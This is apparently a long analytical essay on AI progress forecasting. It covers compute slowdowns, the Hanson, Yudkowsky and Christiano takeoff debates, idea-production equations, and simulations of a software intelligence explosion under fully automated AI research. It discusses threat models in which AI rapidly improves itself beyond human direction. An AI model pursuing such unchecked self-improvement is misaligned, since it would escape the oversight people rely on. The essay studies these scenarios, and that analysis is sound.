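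Whitfill and colleagues based future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in 2025, in which compute growth stays near its past rate until 2028 and then slows. They took the past trend in time horizons to be a doubling every seven months. Relative to that trend, the slowdown would delay a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and one at 80% reliability by seven years. The delay is longer at 80% because those horizons are shorter to begin with, so more of the remaining growth has to take place after compute growth slows.

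The proportional rule holds only if γ stays constant as compute increases. Whitfill and colleagues tested this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family uses the same algorithms at every size, so the comparison isolates the effect of compute. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose roughly in a straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with similar slopes in both families. It levelled off somewhat at the top of that range, and Whitfill and colleagues do not regard the evidence as decisive. When they allowed γ to fall as compute grew, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

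AI has since reached a horizon of about a week on METR's newer tasks, well before the slowdown was due to begin. The doubling time is now closer to four months than seven, and when the trend is faster, less growth remains for the slowdown to delay. The table shows the three trends fitted earlier, all starting from 16 hours in April 2026, with the growth rate halved from January 2028.

| Doubling time before the slowdown | 2,000-hour horizon without a slowdown | With a slowdown | Delay |
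|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | December 2027 | December 2027 | none |
| 131 days | September 2028 | June 2029 | 9 months |
| 196 days | December 2029 | December 2031 | 2 years |

The recent speed-up also raises a problem for the proportional rule itself. Whitfill and colleagues derived the rule from a period in which they treated both growth rates as constant. But METR does not attribute the speed-up at Anthropic since October 2025 to faster growth in training compute. If horizons can grow faster without faster compute growth, something else also drives them, and slower compute growth might slow horizon growth less than the rule implies.

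One candidate is research labour, which Whitfill and colleagues left out of their main model. As they acknowledge, that model cannot produce a software intelligence explosion, and the delays they project apply only if no such explosion happens. In an appendix they add human researchers, whose number at OpenAI had been growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. Halving compute growth then slows horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. On the same estimates, if OpenAI stopped hiring while its compute kept quadrupling every year, horizon growth would slow by only about 14%.

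Lucas's argument applies here too, because companies decide how to divide their compute. The simple rule assumes that compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate. A company that expected a shortage might move compute from training to experiments, or from serving customers to research. This could soften the slowdown for a few years, but not indefinitely, because the share of compute given to any one use can't exceed 100%.

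### Testing a trend forecast

Before extending a trend, a forecaster can list the inputs that grew while it lasted and how fast each one grew. For the time horizon trend, these include training compute, experimental compute and research staff. The list should also include one-time changes. For example, if reasoning models account for much of the growth since 2024, the forecaster has to ask what will provide the next gain of that size.

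The next step is to check whether each input can keep growing at that rate until the forecast date. Simple arithmetic is often enough. A company that spends $20 billion on compute this year and triples its spending every year will spend $1.6 trillion four years from now. If that is implausible, the trend forecast for that year needs a correction, even if the fitted line has been accurate so far.

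To make the correction, the forecaster needs parameters that should stay the same when the inputs slow down. The elasticity γ is a reasonable candidate because it describes how models respond to training and doesn't depend directly on companies' decisions, although it may fall at larger scales. The returns to research effort are less certain, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that such elasticities need not stay constant. Companies choose how to divide compute between training and experiments, so the forecaster should vary that split. Automated AI research might change the relation between inputs and progress altogether, which makes it a separate kind of break that is harder to correct for.

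If no parameter looks stable enough, it is better to publish two forecasts, one with the inputs growing as before and one with them growing half as fast, than a single corrected date that depends on a guess. The forecaster should then track the inputs as well as the horizons, because data on spending and chip deliveries could show a slowdown earlier. If horizon growth fell from 2.8 doublings a year to 1.4, horizons would be only 0.7 doublings below the old trend after six months, which is less than the usual uncertainty in a single measurement.

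## Whether automating AI research breaks the trend

Slower growth in compute would change one input to AI progress. Automating AI research would change who does the research, and some forecasters think that makes past growth rates nearly useless as a guide to what follows. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human researchers produced the past trends.
2. AI systems will take over the researchers' work.
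3. From then on, research labour will grow with AI capability instead of with hiring.
4. Growth rates measured before the changeover therefore say little about growth after it.

The conclusion gives a reason to distrust the trend, but no reason yet to expect faster growth. Anyone who forecasts an acceleration also has to assume that the extra labour will outweigh the rising difficulty of finding improvements. If they expect it to come without warning, they must also assume that the changeover will be quick compared with the time it takes to notice a change in the trend. Most of the disagreement is about these two assumptions.

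The forum post *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a discontinuity, which is a sudden jump in capability that needs no self-improvement. According to its summary, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects both, Christiano expects an explosion without a jump, and Hanson expects neither. But Hanson does expect an economy that doubles every few weeks or months, so someone can reject the argument above without expecting a slow takeoff.

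### From Moore's law to AI research

Yudkowsky traces his version to a conversation with Kurzweil in 2001. Kurzweil had a chart that extended Moore's law to the point where a $1,000 computer matched a human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to continue the curve once there were minds with a billion times as much computing power as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that those minds were what would keep the trend going.

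Yudkowsky thought this had cause and effect the wrong way round. Chips improve because engineers work on them, he wrote in 2013, so faster engineers should give a faster Moore's law. Suppose chip speeds double every 18 months while engineers work at a constant speed, and then the engineers start running on the computers they design. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's example, and the series ends after 36 months. Yudkowsky didn't believe these figures, and claimed only that the new trend would be faster than the old one. For the old trend to continue unchanged, chips would have to become harder to design just when AI took over the work, and by just enough to cancel the engineers' extra speed.

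He also took the opposing view to an extreme. Nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he considered minds a million times faster than ours physically possible. Such minds would do a year of thinking in about 31 seconds, and he asked whether their next generation of chips would still take a year and a half.

The example shows that some change in the researchers would break the trend, but not how large a break to expect from the AI systems that companies will actually build. The 36-month calculation also assumes a fixed group of engineers, although Yudkowsky himself noted that Intel had put exponentially more researcher-hours into successive chips. Part of what AI labour adds would therefore only replace the growth in hiring that the old trend depended on. The first premise, that people produced the trends, is historically true, but there were more of them every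 year, and in AI they also had more compute.

Chan and colleagues apply the argument to software and call an intelligence explosion a "qualitative shift" from the steady progress of recent years. They calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading company could use its present compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. If efficiency kept improving at the current pace after full automation, the automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

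One argument for the importance of labour is that progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that ten times as many would speed progress up by a similar amount, since the extra researchers might duplicate one another's work or wait for the same chips.

The second premise is empirical, and there is already some evidence about it. AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, though Chan and colleagues also list failures that still require people to step in. The claim that AI will do *all* of the work is still a forecast. The third premise is partly arithmetic, because better software lets the same chips run more AI workers. How much progress those workers add is an empirical question that depends on the returns to research effort.

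### Hanson's objection to untested concepts

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this question on a shared blog in late 2008, and a later book, Hanson and Yudkowsky, collects the exchange. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, as farming and industry did, with each invention making the next possible, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway.

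Hanson objected mainly to how Yudkowsky reasoned. New concepts and mechanisms are easy to invent, he wrote, so people should first test them on familiar matters, where data are plentiful, and use only those that pass to reason about the distant future. "Recursive self-improvement", Yudkowsky's name for AI repeatedly improving itself, had not passed such tests. The objection therefore applies to the step from the third premise to the conclusion, where an untested mechanism is supposed to override a well-measured trend.

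Hanson's own scenario came close to satisfying the second and third premises. He imagined an economy of "ems", software copies of scanned human brains, which could turn computers into skilled workers almost immediately. He chose copies because people already know a lot about how human minds behave. He then estimated its growth rate from past growth modes, and in 2008 this led him to expect a doubling time of a week to a month.

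Yudkowsky replied that extra copies were the least interesting possibility. He argued that faster, larger or better-designed minds should achieve far more than a greater number of the same minds, just as no number of chimpanzees can replace one human researcher. Hanson's forecast left these gains out, so Yudkowsky expected it to be too low. Hanson answered that every formal model has to leave out important factors, and that omitting a factor doesn't imply it is negligible.

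Yudkowsky also replied that people who forecast from past cases cannot agree on which cases are relevant. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and Hanson chose the arrival of farming and industry. An online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true. This is a fair criticism, but Yudkowsky conceded that his own approach gave only a direction, "way up", while Hanson's gave a doubling time that someone could later check.

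Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo had the same dispute in 2021. According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, Yudkowsky defended recursive self-improvement as a useful abstraction, while Ngo thought it was wrong, or at least messier to apply to the real world.

Plausible causal models forecast 1970s exchange rates no better than an assumption of no change did, which supports Hanson's caution. His standard still allows for mechanistic models, but their central quantities must first explain familiar data. Researchers can test this by comparing past research effort in chips or software with the progress that followed. A good fit would not prove that the relation holds once AI does the research, and how much weight to give the mechanism before then is a matter of judgement.

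### Christiano's gradual automation

Christiano accepts that AI will speed up its own development but disputes that this will start abruptly. In his 2018 essay, he wrote that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. He expects people to be contributing only modestly to AI research by the time they drop out of it entirely, so removing them won't suddenly speed up progress.

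Yudkowsky went through the essay point by point in September 2021 and then debated it with Christiano. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano's central argument is that when AI first overtakes human researchers, it will be improving AI at about the same speed as they do. If human researchers can double AI capability in a year, an AI system that would need two years to do it alone is still behind them, and AI overtakes them when it also needs about a year. For AI to be doubling its capability every ten seconds when it first overtakes them, it would have to skip all the speeds in between.

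In a second conversation a few days later, with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said he expected AI output to double every year until AI takes over from people, then in six months, then in three. Even this version assumes that people and AI contribute separately. Christiano thought it more likely that they would be most productive together, in which case the acceleration would start before AI could do the work alone.

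A speedup from automating AI research could be hard to detect at first. Suppose human researchers alone would keep METR's time horizon growing by 2.8 doublings a year, and AI's contribution starts at 5% of theirs and doubles every year. After two years, AI adds 20% to the pace, but the horizon is only 0.6 doublings above the old trend, which is within the usual measurement error. After 4.3 years, AI contributes as much as people do, and the horizon is 3.8 doublings above the trend. A forecaster watching the trend would have perhaps a year or two of clear warning before that point.

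If AI's contribution doubles every three months instead, it matches people's contribution after 13 months, when horizons are only about one doubling above the old trend. Automation is just as gradual in this case, so Christiano can be right about the order of events even though the trend provides almost no warning. Measuring uplift directly would reveal the change sooner.

#### Nuclear reactors and chimpanzees

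Yudkowsky answered that smooth causes can have abrupt effects. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons releases the next. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it grows until something stops it. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, 10,000 generations leave practically none in the first case and about 22 million in the second.

How abrupt the change is depends on how quickly the generations follow one another. After 100 generations, the two reactors have about 905 and 1,105 neutrons, a difference of only 22%. Neutron generations last a fraction of a second, but Chan and colleagues note that training a leading AI model can take three months or more. At three months each, 100 generations would take 25 years. An abrupt AI takeoff would need feedback well above the threshold or much shorter generations. Companies might shorten them by repeatedly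 improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

His other main example was human evolution. He argued that chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of the brain "technology" that people have, but far less than 10% of our effect on the world, so a small change to the brain brought a wide range of new abilities at once. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, so usefulness could jump, whereas AI companies work on usefulness directly and should improve it step by step. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because if a small design change could do so much for apes, there may be similar undiscovered changes in AI, whatever its designers are aiming for.

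The evolution of human intelligence shows that such a jump is possible, but one case is weak evidence of how likely it is in AI. Christiano thought the difference between chimpanzees and people came mainly from brain size and similar changes, while Yudkowsky thought brain algorithms had to improve before greater size could help much. How far to rely on the analogy is also a matter of judgement.

#### The jump in Go

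The board game Go provides a more recent test. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. The best program from the AI company DeepMind was about 3,200 points stronger than the leading program of 2012. That gain took about five years, but would have taken 16 at the earlier rate. After allowing for extra hardware and flaws in the ratings, Christiano put DeepMind about ten years ahead of the trend.

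He attributed the jump to a lack of earlier investment. Small teams or single programmers had written most Go programs before a large, well-funded laboratory took up the problem. He expected AI research to be different, because by the time AI could automate it, companies would have invested so much that no one could easily leap ahead. Yudkowsky replied that heavy investment in a field doesn't guarantee investment in the right idea. The Wright brothers' aircraft and the first nuclear reactor were unusual prototypes in large fields.

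So far, the systems automating AI research are the main products of the biggest AI companies, which favours Christiano's view. But progress in Go jumped ten years ahead of a trend several decades old when the resources behind it changed, so a takeoff forecast should leave some probability for a similar jump.

Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone would be allowed to use weaker AI widely enough for it to matter. He pointed out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining time goes on getting permission to sell it. This is a stronger argument against expecting a warning from GDP than against expecting one from research. Software and hardware research is mostly unregulated, as Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, said in the second conversation. Christiano thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people could not or would not use AI for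 AI research and then one day changed their minds, but AI companies already use AI for this research.

### Trends that survive changes of technology

A third reply to the argument is that measured trends often outlast the technologies that produce them. Moore's law continued through many generations and kinds of hardware, each with its own engineering problems. A forecaster who had studied any one of them in detail might have predicted that progress would end when that hardware reached its limits. Yudkowsky set out this case himself before rejecting it. On this view, people have long experience of Moore's law and none of superintelligent machines, so they should trust the trend more than speculation about its causes.

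There is some similar evidence from AI. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. Christiano said that on graphs of how well models predict text, the transformer was only about three times as efficient as an LSTM with later refinements. So a major change in the field was a modest step on this measure. Such trends can stay smooth because they combine many small improvements, and because researchers move to another method when one stops producing gains.

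In all these cases, however, humans did the research both before and after the change. The cases are evidence that a trend can continue through a switch to a new kind of chip or network, but they don't show whether it would keep its pace if AI systems did the research.

Chip design is the closest thing to a test of whether automating research breaks a trend, because computers took over much of the work, including laying out two billion transistors, which no engineer could do by hand. Better chips improved design software, yet transistor counts kept growing at roughly the same rate. The remaining human work may have limited progress, or the problems may have grown harder as the tools improved. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to differ because AI will replace people in a growing share of the tasks, and possibly in all of them.

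Yudkowsky also mentions the possibility that Intel adjusted the growth of its research spending to match what the industry expected of Moore's law, though he knew of no easy way to check this. If so, the trend was smooth partly because of planning, and a company racing its rivals might use better tools to move faster rather than to save money. The history of chips is therefore weak evidence that trends survive partial automation, and it has little bearing on full automation.

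Not every trend in computing continued. Around 2004, the speed of individual processors fell below its exponential trend, while the number of transistors per chip stayed on trend. People who say that "the trend continued" have often used hindsight to choose a trend that did continue.

### Choosing the measure afterwards

Yudkowsky made this complaint more generally, telling Christiano that "trend lines permit anything" because after any event someone can find a quantity that led smoothly up to it. If AI transformed the world in a few days, he expected a survivor to fit a hyperbola to data that included the last three years and declare that everything had gone to plan.

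He suspected Christiano of doing something similar with Go, since Christiano at first expressed progress in "stones", the unit for handicaps. The suspicion was unfounded in this case. Christiano answered that "stones" was only his name for a fixed Elo difference, and that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before DeepMind's successes.

A forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec is a better example of the problem. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that a humanlike mind needs ten trillion operations a second. He extended the trend in computing to predict that $10 million supercomputers would reach that speed before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers by 2030. Christiano took the forecast to imply human-level AI in 2030, which would make it look respectable. Yudkowsky thought it implied 2010, when the first sufficiently powerful machine would exist, which would make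 it a failure. They agreed that the trend in computing had held up well. Moravec hadn't specified clearly enough how computing power would lead to AI.

Yudkowsky criticized that step in *Biology-Inspired AI Timelines*, a December 2021 response to a forecast by Cotra, who accounted for new ideas as algorithmic progress. A related objection is that any invention can be described as "algorithmic progress", meaning a more efficient way of doing something already possible. For example, a rocket could be described as a more efficient way to reach space than climbing a very long ship stood on its end, but extrapolating a trend in shipbuilding would not have given the date of the first rocket.

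The same difficulty affects forecasts of AI capabilities. A language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text, falls smoothly as the model grows. Yudkowsky asked whether any such measure had captured the change people noticed between GPT-2 and GPT-3. He thought a dangerous new kind of AI might show no jump on existing tests but improve much faster on tasks that few people were tracking.

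Erdil supports this with a table from a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article showing what AI could and couldn't do at the time. The table omits answering questions, reading comprehension, generating images, programming and mathematics. Someone who extended every trend in it would have missed the abilities that mattered most nine years later. Erdil notes a similar error in an influential 2013 paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who assumed that computers would do best at tasks for which a programmer could write explicit rules.

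This answer is strongest against forecasts of abilities that nobody measures yet. It is weaker against forecasts of AI research, because much of that work is programming and running experiments, which METR already tests. It still applies to choosing worthwhile research questions, an ability that is poorly measured and in which METR found models much weaker. Forecasters, including those who predict that a trend will break, can deal with the problem of hindsight by naming their measure in advance.

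### Predictions for 2022 to 2026

The 2021 conversations show what each side expected next, though several of the predictions have no fixed date.

| Question | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Value of AI coding tools | Starts below $10 million a year, then doubles about yearly | Could stagnate for five years or leap ahead within two |
| Existing benchmark trends | Mostly continue | Mostly continue, but some break upwards unpredictably |
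| Time from weak to strong human performance | Years on most tasks | Shorter for each new task |
| Investment in AI | Rises fast, eventually to trillions of dollars | Unlikely to reach trillions before AI transforms the world |
| World output | At least one year of 10% growth before AI takes over | Stays near its usual trend until then |

Hanson's view in the 2008 debate suggested that AI would consist of many specialised systems that improved gradually. Before 2022, Yudkowsky already regarded GPT-3, a single model that could attempt many kinds of task, as evidence against that view.

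Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet because they agreed on so much about the near future. Both would have started from published trends, and Yudkowsky said he wouldn't necessarily bet against a benchmark trend with two years of data. He said that he expected business as usual until a sharp end, and that Christiano expected smooth growth all the way to the end. Christiano objected that if the two views made the same predictions until the last moment, Yudkowsky could not claim a better record before then.

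Steady benchmark progress from 2022 to 2025 therefore does little to distinguish Christiano's view from Yudkowsky's. The way companies adopted AI is more informative. They used weak coding assistants first, then delegated larger tasks, and METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up while people were still directing the research. Christiano predicted this order of events, while Yudkowsky only allowed for it. If, for example, Christiano would have given it a probability of 80% and Yudkowsky 40%, seeing it happen would double the odds of Christiano's view relative to Yudkowsky's, which is useful evidence but far from decisive.

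Investment has also moved in the direction Christiano expected. Chan and colleagues report that leading AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. World output has not yet accelerated. This fits Yudkowsky's prediction but doesn't contradict Christiano's, which tied the acceleration to more capable AI and not to a date. Christiano called it unlikely but coherent that AI might take over its own development before it much affected the physical economy. If that happens, his prediction about world output will fail, though his account of gradual automation may still hold.

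Cotra suggested that the main disagreement was over how long an AI system would take to improve itself to a vastly superhuman level with no human help. Christiano thought this time was already finite, though uselessly long, for systems that could attempt the task, and guessed that it halves each year. If it were 16 years now, it would be two years in three years' time. Yudkowsky expected that systems would never reach that level until some threshold, after which the time needed would become short very quickly. Nobody can measure this time directly, but researchers can let successive models work unaided on AI research and record how much they improve before they get stuck. Steady gains from one model to the next would favour Christiano's view. Yudkowsky's view allows for a long run of failures followed by sudden success, so if he is right, even years of poor results would offer little reassurance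 about the next model.

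## Modelling the feedback loop under full automation

Suppose AI systems could do all the research that goes into improving them. Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano relied largely on analogies with chips, chimpanzees and reactors when they argued about what would follow. Economists have an equation for the same problem, in which progress speeds up or slows down depending on the ratio of two numbers.

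### The idea-production equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995, in a theory of how research drives economic growth. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of effective research labour. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the form that appears, with an added constant, in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*:

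growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays fixed, each doubling of A halves the growth rate, so the next doubling takes twice as long. Steady growth therefore needs a growing workforce. The growth rate stays constant only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means that A doubles λ/β times for each doubling of E. This ratio is the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β

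If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, for example, r is 1.2, so five doublings of the workforce produce six doublings of software quality.

### Closing the loop

AI companies have so far increased E mainly by hiring people. Under full automation with a fixed stock of chips, E instead rises in proportion to A, so E = kA for some constant k. This assumes that A measures how efficiently a model uses compute when it runs.

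The step is less secure if A measures how little compute it takes to *train* a model of a given capability. A company can then use the same chips to train a more capable model, which gives it better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A, but call this potentially questionable. A huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to do the work of one genius, in which case capability gains would raise the effective number of researchers by more than they assume.

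Substituting kA for E gives

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = cA^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ

This is the feedback equation dA/dt = cA^(1+e), with e equal to λ − β. Each doubling of A doubles the automated workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The growth rate therefore falls if r is below 1, stays constant if r is 1, giving exponential progress, and rises if r is above 1.

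Not all papers define r the same way. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Like λ/β, this exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but the two values generally differ.

### Running the equation in both directions

Chan and colleagues illustrate the model with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three areas of AI research. With these values, r is 1.386 and λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling takes 2^(−0.39), or 0.763, times as long as the one before. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. By the formula used earlier for *AI 2027*'s curve, nine doublings take about 17 months and multiply A by 512. By then A's percentage growth rate is about 11 times what it was at the start.

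A small λ reverses the result. If β stays at 1.01 but λ is only 0.70, r is 0.693 and each doubling takes 1.24 times as long as the last, so the ninth takes 25 months. The automated researchers still improve their own software, which enlarges the workforce, but the larger workforce can't keep up with the growing difficulty. The table compares both cases with the case where λ equals β.

| Doublings of A | Months if r = 1.386 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.693 |
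|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 13.5 | 17.0 |
| 5 | 14.1 | 22.5 | 36.2 |
| 7 | 16.1 | 31.5 | 65.7 |
| 9 | 17.3 | 40.5 | 111 |

### The trouble with λ = 1.40

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast. But on the usual reading, as Ord explains, λ should be at most 1, because twice as many researchers duplicate some of one another's work and need more coordination, so they make less than twice as much progress. The estimate may include the effect of something else that grew along with the number of researchers, such as compute.

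A forecast needs λ even if r is right, because r determines only whether progress accelerates, while the difference λ − β determines how sharply. Halving both exponents, to 0.70 and 0.505, leaves r at 1.386 but makes each doubling take 0.874 times as long as the last, instead of 0.763 times. Progress then takes 32 months to become ten times as fast, compared with 17 months in the original example.

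Small values of λ − β cause another problem for forecasters who want to report an average date. Suppose a forecaster is sure that r is above 1 but thinks it could be above 1 by any amount, however small. Li and colleagues prove that in their random version of the model, her expected wait until the explosion is then infinite, although the explosion is certain to happen and she can still give a median date.

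It is also unclear whether one fixed λ can describe such a large workforce. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a parameter, missing from the conventional model, for limits on how far researchers can divide the work among themselves. Chan and colleagues also note that economists have tested equations of this kind on growth rates of a few percent a year. In the worked example, A initially grows by about 17% a month.

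### What the infinity means

In the worked example, all the doublings together take 4.5 / (1 − 0.763) months, so A reaches infinity after 19 months.

Li and colleagues get 16.65 months from the same two exponents. They set the initial growth rate to the one that would double A in 4.5 months if it stayed constant. Because the rate rises with A, the first doubling takes 3.94 months, and later doublings also come sooner. The time until A becomes infinite therefore differs by more than two months between two reasonable readings of "a doubling time of 4.5 months". Li and colleagues present such dates as illustrations rather than forecasts.

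An infinite A would mean that an automated researcher could run on no computation, so the equation has to fail before that date. Ord compares this with physics, where researchers take an infinity in a model as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over. Here, that might be training time. Training a leading model can now take three months or more, whereas the seventh doubling takes 27 days and the twentieth takes less than a day.

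Growth can't become infinite in finite time if each new model takes some minimum time to produce, as Ord argues. Li and colleagues calculate that if r is above 1 and better software adds to research labour only after a fixed delay, the total number of software doublings so far is eventually multiplied by r in each delay period. With an r of 1.386 and a delay of three months, that total would eventually rise by 39% every three months, so software would still improve faster than any exponential.

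Ord thinks an explosion would more plausibly go through several phases. Progress would speed up while AI shortened the time needed to produce each new generation of systems. Once that time reached its minimum, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as A approached a ceiling. Progress could stall at the best that neural networks or silicon chips can do, or when the available training data run out, before reaching the highest intelligence that physics allows.

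#### How a limit changes the example

Software can improve only so much on fixed hardware, so r must eventually fall below 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model this by subtracting a fixed amount from r each time software quality doubles, so that r reaches zero at that limit.

Under their rule, even a distant limit can make a large difference to the worked example. Suppose the limit is ten orders of magnitude (about 33 doublings) above the starting point, and λ stays at 1.40. Then r falls below 1 after nine or ten doublings. The pace peaks roughly 20 months in, at about 4.6 times its starting value, and then declines. At the peak, software has improved a thousandfold but is still a factor of ten million below the limit.

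This result depends on r falling from the start. The acceleration would last much longer if r stayed at 1.386 until software was close to the limit, and would end sooner if returns worsened sharply well before then. Davidson and Houlden say their rule could be badly wrong in either direction.

### How large and how fast

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden then asked how fast progress would become and how far it would go before it faded. Their simulation begins when a company deploys AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. From then on the company gets no more compute and never pauses to check that its systems are safe.

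They ran the simulation many times, drawing four numbers at random from these ranges:

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effective λ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The effective λ is lower than in the worked example partly because Davidson and Houlden attribute only half of software progress to AI labour and the other half to compute for experiments. At the medians, each doubling is only about 3% shorter than the last.

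#### The jump at the start

The worked example starts at today's pace, so it omits the immediate speed-up, but full automation would probably enlarge the workforce at once. Chan and colleagues get their figure of millions of automated researchers by dividing the roughly 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) that OpenAI can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model generates on a task that takes a person a working day. The result is 20 million, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten in either direction.

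If λ is 1.40, a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress 1,000^1.4, or about 16,000, times as fast overnight. With an effective λ of 0.3, the same increase would make progress about eight times as fast. The implausible result at 1.40 is a better reason to distrust that value than any single estimate of λ, because it arises at the scale where forecasters want to use that value.

Davidson and Houlden treat extra copies and extra speed separately, since a faster researcher doesn't duplicate her own work. In their calculation, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a combined factor of 15. Their surveys of AI researchers pointed to factors between 10 and 28. They chose a lower median of 8 because weaker AI will already have found some of the easier improvements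 by the time research is fully automated.

A jump like this can matter more than r at first. If full automation made progress eight times as fast, even the case with r = 0.693 would get through its nine doublings in 14 months, compared with 40 months at the old pace, although progress would be slowing down throughout.

#### The distance to the limit

Davidson and Houlden estimate the room for improvement in training efficiency by comparing AI with people. They use an estimate that the brain performs roughly 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning, and they assume that training their automated researcher takes 10^28. AI that learned as efficiently as people would need 10,000 times less compute. Allowing for uncertainty in both figures, they put the gap at two to six orders of magnitude.

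They then guess that learning could become another four to ten orders of magnitude more efficient than it is in people. One reason is that the brain gets very little data for its size. It has about 10^14 connections but, at one data point a second, takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years. A rule of thumb for training language models is to use about 20 data points per connection. Other gains could come from better teaching material and from removing biological constraints, such as slow signals between distant parts of the brain.

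The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the paper treats each order of magnitude as one year of progress.

#### Their forecast

Davidson and Houlden measure the outcome in years of overall AI progress at the recent rate. They assume that software and compute have each supplied half of that progress. If compute is fixed, software therefore has to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one year.

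| Amount of progress | Probability within one year | Probability within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

The 60% figure comes more from the initial jump than from later acceleration. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed at that speed, one year would bring eight years of software progress, which counts as four years of overall progress. In the worked example, r is higher, but the first 12 months bring only about 1.4 years of software progress. Fitting ten years of progress into one takes more than a jump of the median size. Davidson and Houlden think it would need a limit more than ten orders of magnitude away and returns that stay favourable until software is close to that limit.

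To show what such progress would mean, they use Greenblatt's guess about the effect of a millionfold increase in effective compute, or six years of progress. A company that started with 30,000 automated top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, might end up with 30 million far more capable ones thinking 120 times as fast. They estimate that *AI 2027* depicts about this much progress in eight months, and that their own model gives a roughly 20% chance of faster progress than that.

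Changing the model's structure affects the results less than one might expect. In one variant, a company must use some of its efficiency gains to keep shortening its training runs as progress speeds up, but this hardly changes the probabilities. In another, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. The probability of ten years of progress in one year then rises to 32%, but Davidson and Houlden suspect this is because they also used a higher r and a more distant limit in that variant.

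*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose exact numbers deserve little trust. That caution is appropriate because the simulation mostly turns the authors' judgments about four quantities into a distribution, which can't be more precise than those judgments. The most speculative of the four is the distance to the limit. In the comments on a forum version of the paper, one author accepted that the true uncertainty about this distance is far wider than the simulated range, which would put more weight on very dramatic explosions. A wider range would mainly affect the chance of ten years of progress in one year, while the chance of three years of progress in one depends much more on the size of the initial jump.

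## Adding partial automation and bottlenecks

Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins on the day AI can do all the research, so it leaves out the period when AI does some of the tasks and people do the rest. Even after that day, automated researchers need chips, data and time to train new models. Any of these can weaken the feedback, so a forecaster has to add them to the simulation before trusting its estimate of takeoff speed.

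### Davidson's compute-centric framework

In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson ranks AI systems on a single scale, the effective compute it takes to train them. He built on an earlier model by Cotra, who estimated how much compute AGI would need with the algorithms of 2020 and when a training run would be large enough. Cotra let hardware and algorithms improve at steady rates. Davidson makes their progress depend on research, and AI does a growing part of that research. His model repeats four steps:

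1. Spending, hardware and algorithms determine the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. That effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do.
3. AI does its share of the research on chips and algorithms, alongside people.
4. The extra research improves chips and algorithms, which raises effective compute again.

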